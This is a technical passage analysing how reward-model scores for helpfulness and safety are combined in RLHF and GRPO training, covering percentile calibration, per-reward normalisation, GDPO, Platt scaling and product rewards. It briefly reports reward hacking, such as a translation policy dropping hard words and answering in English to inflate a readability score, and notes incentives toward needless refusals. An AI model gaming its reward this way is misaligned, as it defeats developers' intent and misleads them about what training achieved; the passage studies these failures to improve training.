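Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *InfAlign*, define the calibrated reward of a response $y$ as the probability that it outscores a response $z$ from the reference policy, counting ties as half:

$$C(x,y) = P_{z\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big(r(x,z) < r(x,y)\big) + \tfrac12\, P_{z\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big(r(x,z) = r(x,y)\big).$$

A percentile of 0.9 means that the response scores higher than 90% of what the starting model would write for that prompt. Balashankar and colleagues prove three properties of these percentiles. First, they never reverse the order of two responses to the same prompt. Second, they stay the same under any strictly increasing transformation of the scores, such as an offset, a change of scale or a curve that compresses high scores. The transformation can differ between prompts, because each percentile only compares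 responses to the same prompt. Third, if no two responses tie, the percentiles of the starting model's own responses are spread evenly between 0 and 1, whatever the prompt, reward model or starting model.

The method samples 100 responses to each training prompt in advance and ranks new responses against them. The paper's error bound puts all the percentiles for a prompt within 0.14 of their true values with 95% confidence. Tightening the bound to 0.01 would take about 18,000 samples per prompt. A response that outscores all 100 gets a reward of 1, and raising its score further doesn't increase the reward. This cap may be one reason Balashankar and colleagues saw less reward hacking.

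They wanted to raise the win rate, the share of comparisons in which the trained model's response beats the starting model's. The percentile is the right reward for this because a policy's average percentile is its win rate. They trained a PaLM 2 model on one reward at a time and judged it with a larger reward model. At a given KL divergence, training on percentiles gave higher win rates than competing methods for helpfulness and harmlessness, and similar win rates for summarisation.

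A further transformation emphasises low percentiles to adapt the reward to attackers who request many responses and keep the worst. It raised the harmlessness win rate by up to 5% when both models were judged on the worst of several responses.

Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, use the even spread of percentiles for another purpose. They estimate that with normally distributed rewards and $\beta = 0.1$, approximating the normalising term $Z(x)$ by sampling would take about $10^{40}$ responses. With percentile rewards it is a simple integral:

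$$Z(x) = \int_0^1 e^{u/\beta}\,du = \beta\left(e^{1/\beta} - 1\right).$$

For $\beta = 0.1$, this is about 2,200 on every prompt. The best policy therefore makes a response at the top of the range 10 times as likely as before, and a median response about one-fifteenth as likely. Since these targets are known, training can fit them one response at a time, without comparing pairs. On LeetCode programming problems, the method raised an 8-billion-parameter model's average test pass rate from 20.9% to 32.7%, while DPO reached 30.2%.

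### What a percentile leaves out

A percentile doesn't record how far apart two responses are or how good either one is. Suppose a safety model's zero is correct, so its scores are the log-odds that a response is safe. Suppose also that the starting model gives four responses to each of two prompts.

| | Lowest | Second | Third | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety scores, cooking | 3.9 | 4.0 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
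| Safety scores, drug doses | −5 | −4 | −3 | −2 |
| Percentile on either prompt | 0.125 | 0.375 | 0.625 | 0.875 |

The best drug-dose answer has only a 12% chance of being safe, but its percentile is 0.875. The worst cooking answer is 98% likely to be safe, but its percentile is 0.125. A percentile threshold of 0.5 would pass half the starting model's responses to each prompt.

The even spread also means that training moves the policy equally far on every prompt. Balashankar and colleagues prove that the best policy's KL divergence from its starting point doesn't depend on the reward model or the starting model. At $\beta = 0.1$ it is about 1.3 on every prompt. The policy therefore moves as far on the cooking prompt, where the differences in safety may be noise, as it does on the drug-dose prompt.

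This is acceptable when the goal is to beat the starting model as often as possible. It suits safety poorly, because a developer would accept unchanged responses to most prompts in exchange for a large improvement on a few. Neither paper tests a sum of helpfulness and safety percentiles. In such a sum, ten percentile points of safety would always count as much as ten of helpfulness, regardless of how much actual safety or helpfulness changed.

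### Normalising within a group

Percentile calibration uses responses sampled before training. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024, uses fresh ones. At each step, the current policy writes a group of $G$ responses to a prompt, and the algorithm turns each score $r_j$ into an advantage:

$$A_j = \frac{r_j - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

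The update makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. Comparing responses within a group replaces the separate network that PPO trains to predict the expected reward. With a single reward model, subtracting the mean removes any offset that depends on the prompt, and dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale.

With several reward models, the usual practice is to add the scores first and normalise the total. Dividing by the total's standard deviation rescales helpfulness and safety together, so their relative scales still matter. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) measures each reward's influence by its correlation with the advantage. If the rewards are uncorrelated and the group is large, this correlation is the reward's standard deviation divided by that of the total. For two rewards with standard deviations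 of 1 and 5, the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98, so the less variable reward has little influence on training.

Their remedy is to normalise each reward separately and then add:

$$A_j = \sum_i \frac{r_{i,j} - \operatorname{mean}(r_i)}{\operatorname{std}(r_i)}.$$

With two uncorrelated rewards, both correlations become 0.71. Multiplying one model's scores by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, no longer changes the result. The earlier argument that only a weighted sum still works when scores are offset doesn't apply here, because it covered rules that rate each response only from its own scores, and this rule also uses the scores of the other responses in the group.

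Ichihara and colleagues tested the method on translation from English, rewarding both accuracy and readability. For Japanese, they trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and had GPT-4o-mini compare its output with the starting model's.

| | Accuracy score | Readability score | Preferred to starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.65 | 0.67 | |
| Rewards added, then normalised | 0.60 | 0.90 | 35.6% |
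| Rewards normalised, then added | 0.66 | 0.69 | 68.8% |

Readability scores varied more than accuracy scores, and the model trained with ordinary GRPO raised its readability score by avoiding difficult Japanese words, to the point of answering in English. In the Chinese version of the task, 68.7% of outputs were not in Chinese under ordinary GRPO, compared with 5.6% when each score was normalised separately.

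Fixing the reward directly worked almost as well as normalising each score separately. When the researchers penalised output in the wrong language, ordinary GRPO's win rate on the Chinese task rose from 33.2% to 71.5%, compared with 74.0% for separate normalisation with the same penalty. So most of the damage came from a readability score that rewarded English text, and separate normalisation limited it by reducing that score's influence.

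Giving rewards equal influence can also keep training from improving any of them much. In another experiment, one reward model favoured long responses while a second reward favoured responses close to a reference length. After separate normalisation, both scores barely changed during training. Ichihara and colleagues consider this the best outcome when both rewards matter, but they acknowledge that equal weights can be a problem when priorities differ, as with safety and style. A developer who cared more about one of the two length rewards would see little benefit from the training.

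### GDPO and the size of an update

Nvidia's *GDPO* (January 2026) also normalises each reward separately, but for a different reason. Suppose a task has two rewards, each 0 or 1, and the policy writes responses in groups of two. In one group, the better response earns one reward and the other earns none, so the totals are 0 and 1. In a second group, the better response earns both, so the totals are 0 and 2. Normalising the totals, using the sample standard deviation, gives advantages of −0.71 and 0.71 in both groups. Normalising each reward separately keeps these values for the first group but gives −1.41 and 1.41 for the second, so the response that earned both rewards produces a stronger update. GDPO then rescales the advantages across the whole batch to keep their overall size steady when developers add more rewards.

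Both methods agree on which response is better, so the example concerns how strongly to update on one prompt compared with another. It also depends on the rewards being 0 or 1. With two responses, any gap in a reward normalises to the same size, so two learned scores that each differ by 0.001 between the responses would also produce −1.41 and 1.41.

Another example in the paper doesn't work as described. Three responses score (1, 1, 0) on one reward and (0, 0, 1) on the other, so every total is 1 and ordinary GRPO has no signal to learn from. Normalising the rewards separately is supposed to recover a signal, but with equal weights the normalised rewards cancel exactly, because the second reward is always one minus the first.

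The experiments still favour GDPO over ordinary GRPO on most measures. The first experiment trained two small Qwen models to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for the required format. Averaged over five runs, the smaller model's accuracy was 32.8% with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO, and the larger model's was 40.9% and 39.2%. Omitting the division by the standard deviation, which also separates the two groups in the example, resulted in the smaller model using the correct format 0% of the time.

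For mathematics, one reward was for a correct answer and the other for a response of at most 4,000 tokens. Across three models and five benchmarks, GDPO was more accurate in 10 of 15 comparisons, less accurate in four and equal in one. In all 15, fewer of its responses exceeded the limit. Its largest accuracy advantage was with a 1.5-billion-parameter model on AIME, a difficult competition, where it scored 29.4% against 23.1%. That model had scored 29.8% before training, so GDPO mostly avoided a loss.

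In programming, models trained with GDPO on two rewards wrote code that passed more tests than code from GRPO-trained models on all four benchmarks. With a third reward for code that runs without errors, pass rates were about equal, but the GDPO-trained models wrote code with fewer bugs, and fewer of their responses ran too long.

Results from other groups are more mixed. Ye, Saveris and colleagues (*BalCapRL*, 2026) applied GDPO to three continuous rewards for image captions and report better performance than with GRPO. They point out that separate normalisation can distinguish two captions with the same total, which ordinary GRPO can't do. Whether this helps depends on the weights. If the weights express what the developer wants, captions with equal totals are equally good and should receive the same advantage.

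*SAW* (He, Bi and colleagues, 2026) repeated the tool-calling comparison on a newer version of the benchmark. GDPO scored higher than GRPO with the smaller model (33.8% against 32.6%) but lower with the larger one (35.6% against 36.3%).

*Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* has the most relevant test for helpfulness and safety, comparing the methods on three datasets using learned reward models. On the first dataset, GDPO's average score was 3.20 and the ordinary sum's was 3.26. On the other two, their scores differed by at most 0.01. Normalising the rewards separately therefore brought no benefit here, although the two scores may have had similar spreads to begin with. Multiplying the rewards gave practically the same results as adding them.

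### When one reward is easier

In the mathematics experiment, the policy learned to keep its answers short within about 100 steps, while its accuracy fell. *GDPO* tried to correct this by lowering the weight on length. It trained a 7-billion-parameter model with length weights of 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, keeping the weight on correctness at 1. Weights of 0.75 and 0.5 changed the share of overlong AIME answers by at most 1.3 percentage points, and only 0.25 clearly relaxed the limit.

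A calculation suggests one reason. Suppose 16 responses include 8 correct ones, and only one response is too long. Normalised correctness is +1 or −1. The overlong response gets −3.87 for length, and each of the others gets 0.26, because a rare failure lies many standard deviations from the mean. With a length weight of $w$, a correct but overlong answer beats a wrong but short one only if

$$1 - 3.87w > -1 + 0.26w,$$

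which requires $w$ below about 0.48. At weights of 1, 0.75 and 0.5, GDPO would prefer the wrong answer, and at 0.25 it would prefer the correct one. This can't be the whole explanation, because ordinary GRPO also responded weakly to the middle weights, and it prefers the correct answer whenever $w$ is below 1.

What worked better was to make the easier reward conditional on the harder one. The policy then receives

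$$\tilde r_{\text{easy}} = r_{\text{easy}} \cdot \mathbf{1}[\,r_{\text{hard}} \ge t\,],$$

where the last factor is 1 when the harder reward reaches the threshold $t$ and 0 when it doesn't.

In this experiment, a short answer earned the length reward only if it was correct. The table shows the AIME results for the 7-billion-parameter model.

| | Accuracy | Answers over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.4% | 85.6% |
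| GRPO, length always rewarded | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO, length always rewarded | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, length rewarded only if correct | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, length rewarded only if correct | 57.7% | 12.3% |

When the length reward was given only for correct answers, training with GDPO raised accuracy instead of lowering it, and still removed most of the overlong answers. Changing the length weight then had a steadier effect. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's account of training on one or a few GPUs, also recommends giving secondary rewards only for correct answers. It reports that four runs with GDPO failed to beat a single reward built that way.

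Applying this rule to helpfulness and safety would bring back the offset problem in two ways. The threshold $t$ needs a safety score with a meaningful level, as Llama 2's gate does. The zero given to a failing response must also be lower than any score a passing response could receive. A length reward of 0 or 1 satisfies this, but learned helpfulness scores can be negative, so a safe response with a helpfulness score of −1 would rank below an unsafe one that received 0.

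### An exchange rate set by the sample

Suppose four responses to a prompt score 1, 2, 3 and 4 for helpfulness, and 0.50, 0.51, 0.49 and 0.50 for safety. The population standard deviations are 1.118 and 0.00707. The table shows the raw sum and the sums after each kind of rescaling, with percentiles calculated from these four responses alone.

| Response | Helpfulness | Safety | Raw sum | Sum of percentiles | Sum of normalised scores |
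|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 0.63 | −1.34 |
| Second | 2 | 0.51 | 2.51 | 1.25 | 0.97 |
| Third | 3 | 0.49 | 3.49 | 0.75 | −0.97 |
| Fourth | 4 | 0.50 | 4.50 | 1.38 | 1.34 |

After normalisation, the second response scores 0.97 and the third scores −0.97, although the second is one point less helpful and only 0.02 points safer. Training would make the second more likely and the third less likely. Using percentiles instead ranks the two responses in the same order.

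Dividing each score by its standard deviation weights the scores relative to each other by the ratio of their standard deviations. Here one unit of safety counts as much as $1.118/0.00707$, or about 158, units of helpfulness, so a safety difference of 0.02 outweighs a helpfulness difference of up to about 3.2. This ratio results from four responses that happened to be almost equally safe, and no annotator or developer chose it.

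The rate also changes when an unrelated response changes. Suppose the first response had been dangerous, with a safety score of −3.5. The standard deviation of the safety scores would rise to 1.73, and one unit of safety would be worth only 0.65 units of helpfulness. The third response would then outscore the second by 1.02 to 0.14, although neither has changed.

Rownak, Bhatti and Ahmed (2026), in *Preference-Conditioned Group-Relative Policy Optimization for Terminally Constrained Multi-Objective Control*, prove the general result while designing a controller for hybrid trucks. If a developer chooses weights $w_i$ and the rewards have standard deviations $s_i$ within the group, separate normalisation is equivalent to using the weights

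$$\tilde w_i = \frac{w_i/s_i}{\sum_j w_j/s_j}.$$

In the example, an even split becomes 99.4% safety and 0.6% helpfulness. If the standard deviations all differ, normalising each objective separately changes every choice of weights except those that put all the weight on one objective. The distortion also changes during training, because the standard deviations depend on the current policy. Rownak and colleagues therefore add the objectives first and normalise afterwards, which preserves the chosen weights. They can do this because engineers had already put their six costs, such as fuel and emissions, on a common scale. Separately trained reward models have no common scale, which is why separate normalisation appeals to people who use them.

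Rescaling each score by its own spread is a defensible default. If nobody knows how the scales compare, giving each reward the same influence on the update at least prevents one from dominating the rest. But equal influence is a property of the algorithm, and it doesn't establish how much helpfulness a gain in safety is worth.

Dividing by a small standard deviation also enlarges the reward model's errors, which account for much of the variation in scores when responses barely differ in true quality. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that the error in a GRPO update has a lower bound inversely proportional to the variance of the reward, other things being equal. In the example, the variance of the safety scores is 1/25,000 that of the helpfulness scores.

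He and colleagues point out that late in training, a reward the policy has nearly mastered still fluctuates a little, and GDPO gives those fluctuations the same influence as real differences in a reward the policy is still learning. In their four-response example, variations of ±0.05 in the nearly mastered reward become ±1.41 and reverse the order of two responses.

### Attempts to repair the weights

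He and colleagues propose weighting each reward by its coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean. A reward that the model has nearly mastered has a high mean and a small spread, so its weight falls. Adding these weights to GDPO raised tool-calling accuracy from 33.8% to 34.0% for the smaller model and from 35.6% to 36.6% for the larger.

The mean depends on the offset. The helpfulness scores 1, 2, 3 and 4 have a coefficient of variation of 0.45, but adding 10 to each reduces it to 0.09. For rewards that can be zero or negative, the method first subtracts the lowest possible value. A learned score has no known minimum, so He and colleagues suggest using the lowest score in the batch. One unusually bad response could then change the weights for every prompt.

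Another fix reduces a reward's weight as its average approaches the maximum. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the weight by $(1-s)^\gamma$, where $s$ is the batch average rescaled so that the lowest possible reward is 0 and the highest is 1, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the effect. In mathematics, this was more accurate than GDPO in 12 of 15 comparisons, though each configuration had only one training run. The method suits rewards with a known minimum and maximum, such as the share of tests passed, but not scores learned from comparisons, which have neither. Applied to a safety reward, it would also weaken the training signal against the remaining failures once most responses were safe, which is when those failures might matter most.

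A simpler option is to measure the mean and standard deviation of each reward model's scores once and keep them fixed. Ichihara and colleagues tried this on Japanese translation, using statistics from an earlier year's data. This method also prevented reward hacking and did only slightly worse than normalising every group. They conclude that a reasonable scale matters more than normalising each group, but warn that the statistics differ between kinds of text.

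If the statistics are fixed, the normalised sum is an ordinary weighted sum with weights $w_i/\sigma_i$, where $\sigma_i$ is the measured standard deviation. Offsets cancel when comparing responses to the same prompt, and safety has the same exchange rate on every prompt. That rate still depends on which responses the developer measured, but the developer can see it, test it and change it. The standard deviation should be measured among responses to the same prompt, because pooling prompts would mix in differences between their offsets.

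*Quark Medical Alignment* (2026) describes a similar method for combining 0-or-1 checks with continuous reward scores, using statistics from a frozen reference set. The method also clips extreme values, which makes offsets matter again.

### When the sampled responses are dangerous

If the four safety scores in the example were −5.00, −4.99, −5.01 and −5.00, normalising them would give the same values as before (0, 1.41, −1.41 and 0). The second response would get a strongly positive safety advantage, although a score of −4.99 on a correctly placed log-odds scale means it has less than a 1% chance of being safe. Normalising can therefore give a response a positive safety advantage even when every response in the group is unsafe.

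Subtracting the mean causes no harm by itself, since an ordinary sum also ignores the scores' common level. But suppose the policy later writes four responses to a dangerous request, and one is a safe refusal. The refusal would score far above the rest, and dividing by the standard deviation would shrink its lead.

| Response | Helpfulness | Safety | Raw sum | Sum of normalised scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
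| Refusal | 1 | 4 | 5 | 0.39 |
| Dangerous answer | 2 | −5 | −3 | −1.02 |
| Dangerous answer | 3 | −5 | −2 | −0.13 |
| Dangerous answer | 4 | −5 | −1 | 0.76 |

The refusal has the highest raw sum, by 6 points. After normalisation, the most helpful dangerous answer has the highest advantage, so training reinforces it more than the refusal. That answer also ranks first when percentiles are used, by 1.25 to 1.00. A lone refusal would stand out more in a larger group under normalisation, but normalisation would still magnify a trivial safety difference when all the responses are about equally safe, and shrink a huge one when some are safe and others are dangerous.

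A developer could raise the weight on safety until the refusal scored highest, but the same weight would apply to the harmless prompt, where 0.02 of safety already outweighed a full point of helpfulness. A gate on the normalised safety score would not help either. Whenever the scores in a group differ, at least one is above their mean, so at least one response would always pass a gate set at zero.

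## Can labels or fixed-scale graders give scores an absolute meaning?

An annotator can judge whether a response is safe without comparing it with another response. With enough of these judgements, a developer can convert a reward model's arbitrary scores into estimates of the chance that a response is safe. The developer can fit this conversion after training the reward model, or instead use a safety model trained with labels or written grading instructions.

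Rating responses individually can also show how often a model fails, which comparisons alone can't. Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026), in *Preferred, Not Safer*, collected 26,804 comparisons of medical answers from 13 language models, along with clinicians' ratings of individual answers on a scale from −2 to +2. For the most preferred model, 18.0% of the harmlessness ratings were −1 or lower, meaning a clinically significant failure, compared with 6.8% for one of the least preferred models. The models didn't all answer the same questions, so these figures don't show which model is safer.

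### Fitting a curve from scores to labels

Suppose a safety model trained on comparisons gives a response the score $r$, and annotators have labelled some held-out responses safe or unsafe. Platt scaling, a standard statistical method, estimates the probability that a response is safe as

$$p = \sigma(a\,r + b),$$

with $a$ and $b$ chosen to make the labels as likely as possible. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, recommends this for reward scores because $a$ corrects the scale and $b$ corrects the offset. The developer can then set a threshold on the probability, such as 0.9, instead of on the raw score.

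The threshold of 0.9 keeps its meaning when the reward model changes, provided the developer fits the curve again. If a retrained model returns $r' = k r + c$, the new fit gives

$$a' = \frac{a}{k}, \qquad b' = b - \frac{a c}{k},$$

and every response keeps the same probability. With $a = 1$ and $b = 0$, for example, a threshold of 0.9 corresponds to a raw score of 2.2. If retraining adds 3 to every score, $b$ becomes −3 and the raw cut-off moves to 5.2.

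The curve always rises, so it never changes the order of responses. For a gate, fitting the curve amounts to choosing the raw threshold from labels instead of by eye. *Improving LLM Safety and Helpfulness using SFT and DPO* chose its thresholds by eye, and labels would have shown how many responses they misclassified.

A developer should choose the threshold on one set of labels and test it on another. For example, *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) divides its labelled answers into ten parts, finds the lowest threshold at which the accepted answers in nine parts reach a target accuracy, and tests that threshold on the tenth. A safety gate could use the same procedure with a target such as "99% of the responses that pass are safe".

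Other curves are possible. Temperature scaling divides the score by a constant and has no $b$, so it can't correct an offset. Isotonic regression fits any rising step function, so it is more flexible but overfits more easily. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) compared several methods on the combined verdicts of language-model judges. Isotonic regression memorised the data when there were few distinct scores, while Platt scaling was the most robust. Beta calibration had a lower prediction loss than Platt scaling on one benchmark (0.006 against 0.022) and a higher one on another (0.016 against 0.012).

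Some tests of reward models don't check the scale's zero point. *WildReward* (2026) applied Platt scaling to the gap between two responses' scores. When the gap exceeded 0.2, which happened for about half the pairs, the reward model picked the better response 87% of the time. This is evidence that larger gaps mean more reliable choices. But adding the same constant to every score leaves the gaps unchanged, so the result doesn't show whether a single score has an absolute meaning.

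### Offsets that vary by prompt

A single curve can correct only one offset. Suppose a safety model scores medical answers 2 points too high and legal answers 2 points too low. The table shows four equally common kinds of response.

| Response | Score | Actual chance of being safe | Estimate from the best curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, worse | 0 | 12% | 50% |
| Medical, better | 4 | 88% | 88% |
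| Legal, worse | −4 | 12% | 12% |
| Legal, better | 0 | 88% | 50% |

The best curve is $\sigma(r/2)$, and it fits the pooled data perfectly, since exactly half of the responses scoring 0 are safe. A standard calibration test would find no error. But a gate at 40% passes the worse medical answers, and a gate at 60% rejects the better legal ones. Roitman warns that the same reward score may mean different things for a coding question and a creative writing prompt.

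Fitting a separate $b$ for each topic would fix the problem in the example, but it would require labels for every topic. Roitman cites work in which 50 labelled examples were enough to restore most of a model's calibration on new data, and suggests collecting 50 to 200. With a known slope and the safety rates in the table, 50 labels would give a topic's offset with a standard error of about 0.44. If only 2% of responses on a topic were unsafe, 50 labels would include about one unsafe response, and the standard error would be about 1.0. A single $b$ per topic would also not correct for offsets that vary within the topic.

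A developer can also give the calibration method other information besides the score. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) includes response length, because language models acting as judges often favour longer answers regardless of quality. A developer could add a topic label in the same way.

*From Atomic Evidence to Logical Composition* (2026) adds each answer's rank among the answers to the same question and how many standard deviations its score is from their average. Prompt-dependent offsets don't affect either quantity. This approach suits multiple-choice questions, where exactly one option is right, better than safety, where all the responses to a prompt may be unsafe.

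### Why the fit expires

Retraining the reward model requires a new fit. Training the policy can also make the old fit wrong, even if the reward model stays the same, because the policy starts to write different kinds of responses. Roitman lists this drift as an unsolved problem in calibrating reward models. The old curve will probably overestimate the chance that the new responses are safe, since reinforcement learning favours responses that the safety model overrates.

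Models trained directly on labels can also be poorly calibrated. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, tested nine guard models, which are classifiers that screen prompts or responses for harmful content. They measured calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. Even the best guard model had an average error of 11.4% when judging responses, and many predictions had confidence above 90%, which was higher than their accuracy justified.

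The error also depended on which chatbot had written the responses. For Llama-Guard, it was 10.5% on responses from Llama 2 and 49.4% on responses from Solar. Some of the difference may be due to chance, because the sets were probably small (two guard models classified one set perfectly). Still, the variation is large enough that developers should label new samples as the policy changes, whichever kind of safety model they use.

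### DeepSeek's separate queries

*DeepSeek-R1* describes a safety model trained only on individual safe-or-unsafe labels, much like Pandit and colleagues' classifier. Its helpfulness model was trained on pairs of responses instead. An earlier DeepSeek model produced the pairs and judged each one four times, with the responses in random order, and DeepSeek kept only pairs with a clear average difference. The helpfulness model scores only the final answer, while the safety model scores the reasoning as well.

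DeepSeek assigned each general query to either a helpfulness dataset or a safety dataset, and the policy received only the corresponding reward. No response got both scores, so DeepSeek didn't have to decide how much helpfulness a unit of safety is worth.

The drawback is that neither reward measures both safety and helpfulness. On a safety query, a flat refusal and a careful, useful answer get about the same reward if both are clearly safe. This could encourage needless refusals, especially if the dataset includes harmless requests that sound dangerous. On a helpfulness query, the safety model doesn't score the response.

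The trade-off also remains, and now depends on the mix of queries. DeepSeek trains with GRPO, which normalises rewards, so the scale of each reward model has little effect on its influence, but doubling the share of safety queries would roughly double the influence of safety. The normalisation also discards the zero that the labels provide. The labels help the safety model learn what counts as safe, but training doesn't use the level of its scores.

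DeepSeek also added a reward for writing in the right language, equal to the share of words in that language. This reward lies between 0 and 1, so its influence again depends on the scale of the helpfulness scores. A helpfulness gain of 2 would outweigh a complete switch to another language, but if the helpfulness scores were a tenth as large, the same improvement would add only 0.2 and would not. DeepSeek used the preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 training steps, because longer training on them led to reward hacking.

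### Multiplying two grades

OpenAI uses both scores on the same response and multiplies them. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe the method, which OpenAI used to train GPT-5. One reward model grades safety from 0 to 1, where 1 means full compliance with OpenAI's written policy, 0 means a severe or definite violation, and values in between mark minor or borderline violations. The other grades helpfulness from 0 to 1. The reward is

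$$r = h \cdot s.$$

A response with a severe violation gets no reward, however helpful it is. A response can receive a high helpfulness grade either by doing what the user asked or by explaining a refusal and offering safe alternatives. Training therefore rewards the policy for doing more than simply refusing when it can't safely give a full answer.

The main experiment compared two versions of a model similar to o4-mini, one trained to refuse unsafe requests and the other trained with the new method. OpenAI tested them on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, with four responses to each prompt. The new method improved safety on dual-use prompts, which could have either a legitimate or a harmful purpose, and left it about the same on others. Among safe responses to malicious prompts, helpfulness rose by more than one point on a four-point scale.

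Yuan and colleagues also had people judge responses to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, without showing them OpenAI's policy. The table's second comparison is between two released models, which differ in many ways besides safety training.

| | Judged safe | Judged more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Test model, refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Test model, safe-completion training | 90% | 53% |
| o3, refusal training | 85% | 32% |
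| GPT-5 Thinking, safe-completion training | 90% | 56% |

The remaining failures were also milder. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, a language model rated 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe responses as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. The human judgements are the best evidence, because the people judging applied their own standards rather than the policy the reward model enforced.

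These results support safe-completion training as a whole more than they support multiplying the two grades. The training also changed the example responses the model learned from before reinforcement learning, teaching it to choose between a full answer, a limited answer and a refusal with alternatives. Yuan and colleagues don't compare the product with a weighted sum of the same grades, and a sum might have done nearly as well with the same examples and definition of helpfulness.

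### When a grader is too lenient

Ranking responses by the product of their grades gives the same order if all of one grader's grades are multiplied by the same positive number, but the order can change if the same number is added to them. The table shows two responses to each of two prompts. The last column assumes that the safety grader's grades are 0.2 too high, up to its maximum of 1.

| Response | Helpfulness | Safety | Product | Safety halved | Safety 0.2 too high |
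|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed answer | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.225 | **0.63** |
| More general answer | 0.6 | 0.8 | **0.48** | **0.24** | 0.60 |
| Dangerous instructions | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | **0.18** |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | **0.10** | **0.05** | 0.10 |

Halving the safety grades leaves both choices unchanged, but shifting them by 0.2 reverses both. A shift of 0.1 is enough to tie the first pair. The second reversal is more serious because the dangerous instructions were supposed to receive no reward and now score higher than a refusal.

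A shift like this can happen even when the model isn't faulty. *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* (2026) examines how safety scores change across 15 wordings of the same question. A grader may also be lenient on some topics and strict on others, which would recreate the prompt-dependent offsets of comparison-trained models. A developer can detect the grader's error by having people grade the same responses, but a score trained only on comparisons has no correct value to check against.

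Multiplying the scores also sets an exchange rate between them. For small changes, one unit of safety is worth $h/s$ units of helpfulness, which is 1.8 for the detailed answer in the table and 0.75 for the more general one. Unlike the rate from dividing by a standard deviation, this rate doesn't depend on which other responses were sampled from the policy.

Which answer wins depends on how the designers space the grades. If they gave the detailed answer's borderline violation 0.6 instead of 0.5, that answer would win by 0.54 to 0.48. The two ends of the scale are fairly clearly defined, but the values between them reflect the designers' judgement about how much helpfulness can make up for a minor violation.

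*ThinkSafe* (2026) takes its fixed scale from a guard model: the safety reward is the probability the model assigns to a response being safe. If that guard model is as overconfident as the ones Liu and colleagues tested, most rewards will be close to 0 or 1, with little guidance in between. *SaFeR-VLM* (2025) first applies a safety gate, then gives each response that passes a grade from 1 to 10. Because the lowest grade is 1, a developer can give every failing response 0 and be certain that it ranks below those that pass.

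### Sparrow's two combinations

Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot, combined the same kinds of scores in two ways. Glaese, McAleese and colleagues trained a preference model on comparisons and a rule model on labels (*Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, 2022). The rule model estimates the probability $q_i$ that Sparrow followed rule $i$, for example the rule against giving medical advice.

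When answering a user, Sparrow generated eight responses and chose the one with the highest value of

$$\sigma(r - \bar r)\,\Big(\prod_{i=1}^{n} q_i\Big)^{1/n},$$

where $r$ is the preference score and $\bar r$ is its average on a validation set. Subtracting one average for all prompts doesn't remove prompt-dependent offsets. Suppose one response has a preference score 1 above the average and a rule term of 0.6, and another has an average preference score and a rule term of 0.8. The first wins by 0.44 to 0.40. If an offset adds 3 to both preference scores, the second wins by 0.76 to 0.59, because the sigmoid is nearly flat at high scores.

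Breaking a single rule also lowers the rule term only slightly. Glaese and colleagues collected labels for 23 rules. If all 23 enter the formula, and a response almost certainly breaks one of them ($q = 0.01$) and certainly follows the rest, the rule term is still 0.82. A response that people like more could therefore win despite a clear violation. Taking the minimum of the rule probabilities would prevent this, and would be meaningful here because they are all on the same scale.

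For reinforcement learning, Glaese and colleagues added the preference and rule scores instead. They first normalised each score with a running mean and standard deviation, because the two models' outputs had different ranges. The standard deviations therefore determined how much a one-point change in the raw preference score counted relative to a one-point change in the raw rule score.

The training of Sparrow's preference model included an early attempt to give zero a meaning. When raters marked every response in a comparison as bad, the loss treated an imaginary response with a score of 0 as the winner, which pushed the real responses' scores below zero. The loss had no matching term for comparisons in which every response was good, so only part of the scale was tied to an absolute judgement. Safe RLHF later used a similar imaginary response for its safety labels.

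### Fitting the weights to a required ranking

Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, point out that Sparrow's designers didn't check whether the combined reward ranked responses correctly. Their own method, also from OpenAI, chooses the weights to produce the right ranking. It starts with a helpfulness model trained on comparisons and adds a weighted sum of rule scores:

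$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) + \sum_{i} w_i\,\phi_i(x,y).$$

Most of the $\phi_i$ are probabilities that a statement about the response is true, for example that it contains an apology or judgemental language. A language model estimates them by answering yes-or-no questions. Researchers labelled 518 responses by hand to refine the questions.

For each training prompt, the team generated four responses of known quality. A request that the chatbot should refuse would get an ideal refusal, two flawed refusals and one response with forbidden content. The weights minimise the average of

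$$\max\big(0,\; 1 + R(x,y_b) - R(x,y_a)\big)$$

over all pairs in which $y_a$ should rank above $y_b$. The loss is zero once the better response leads by at least 1.

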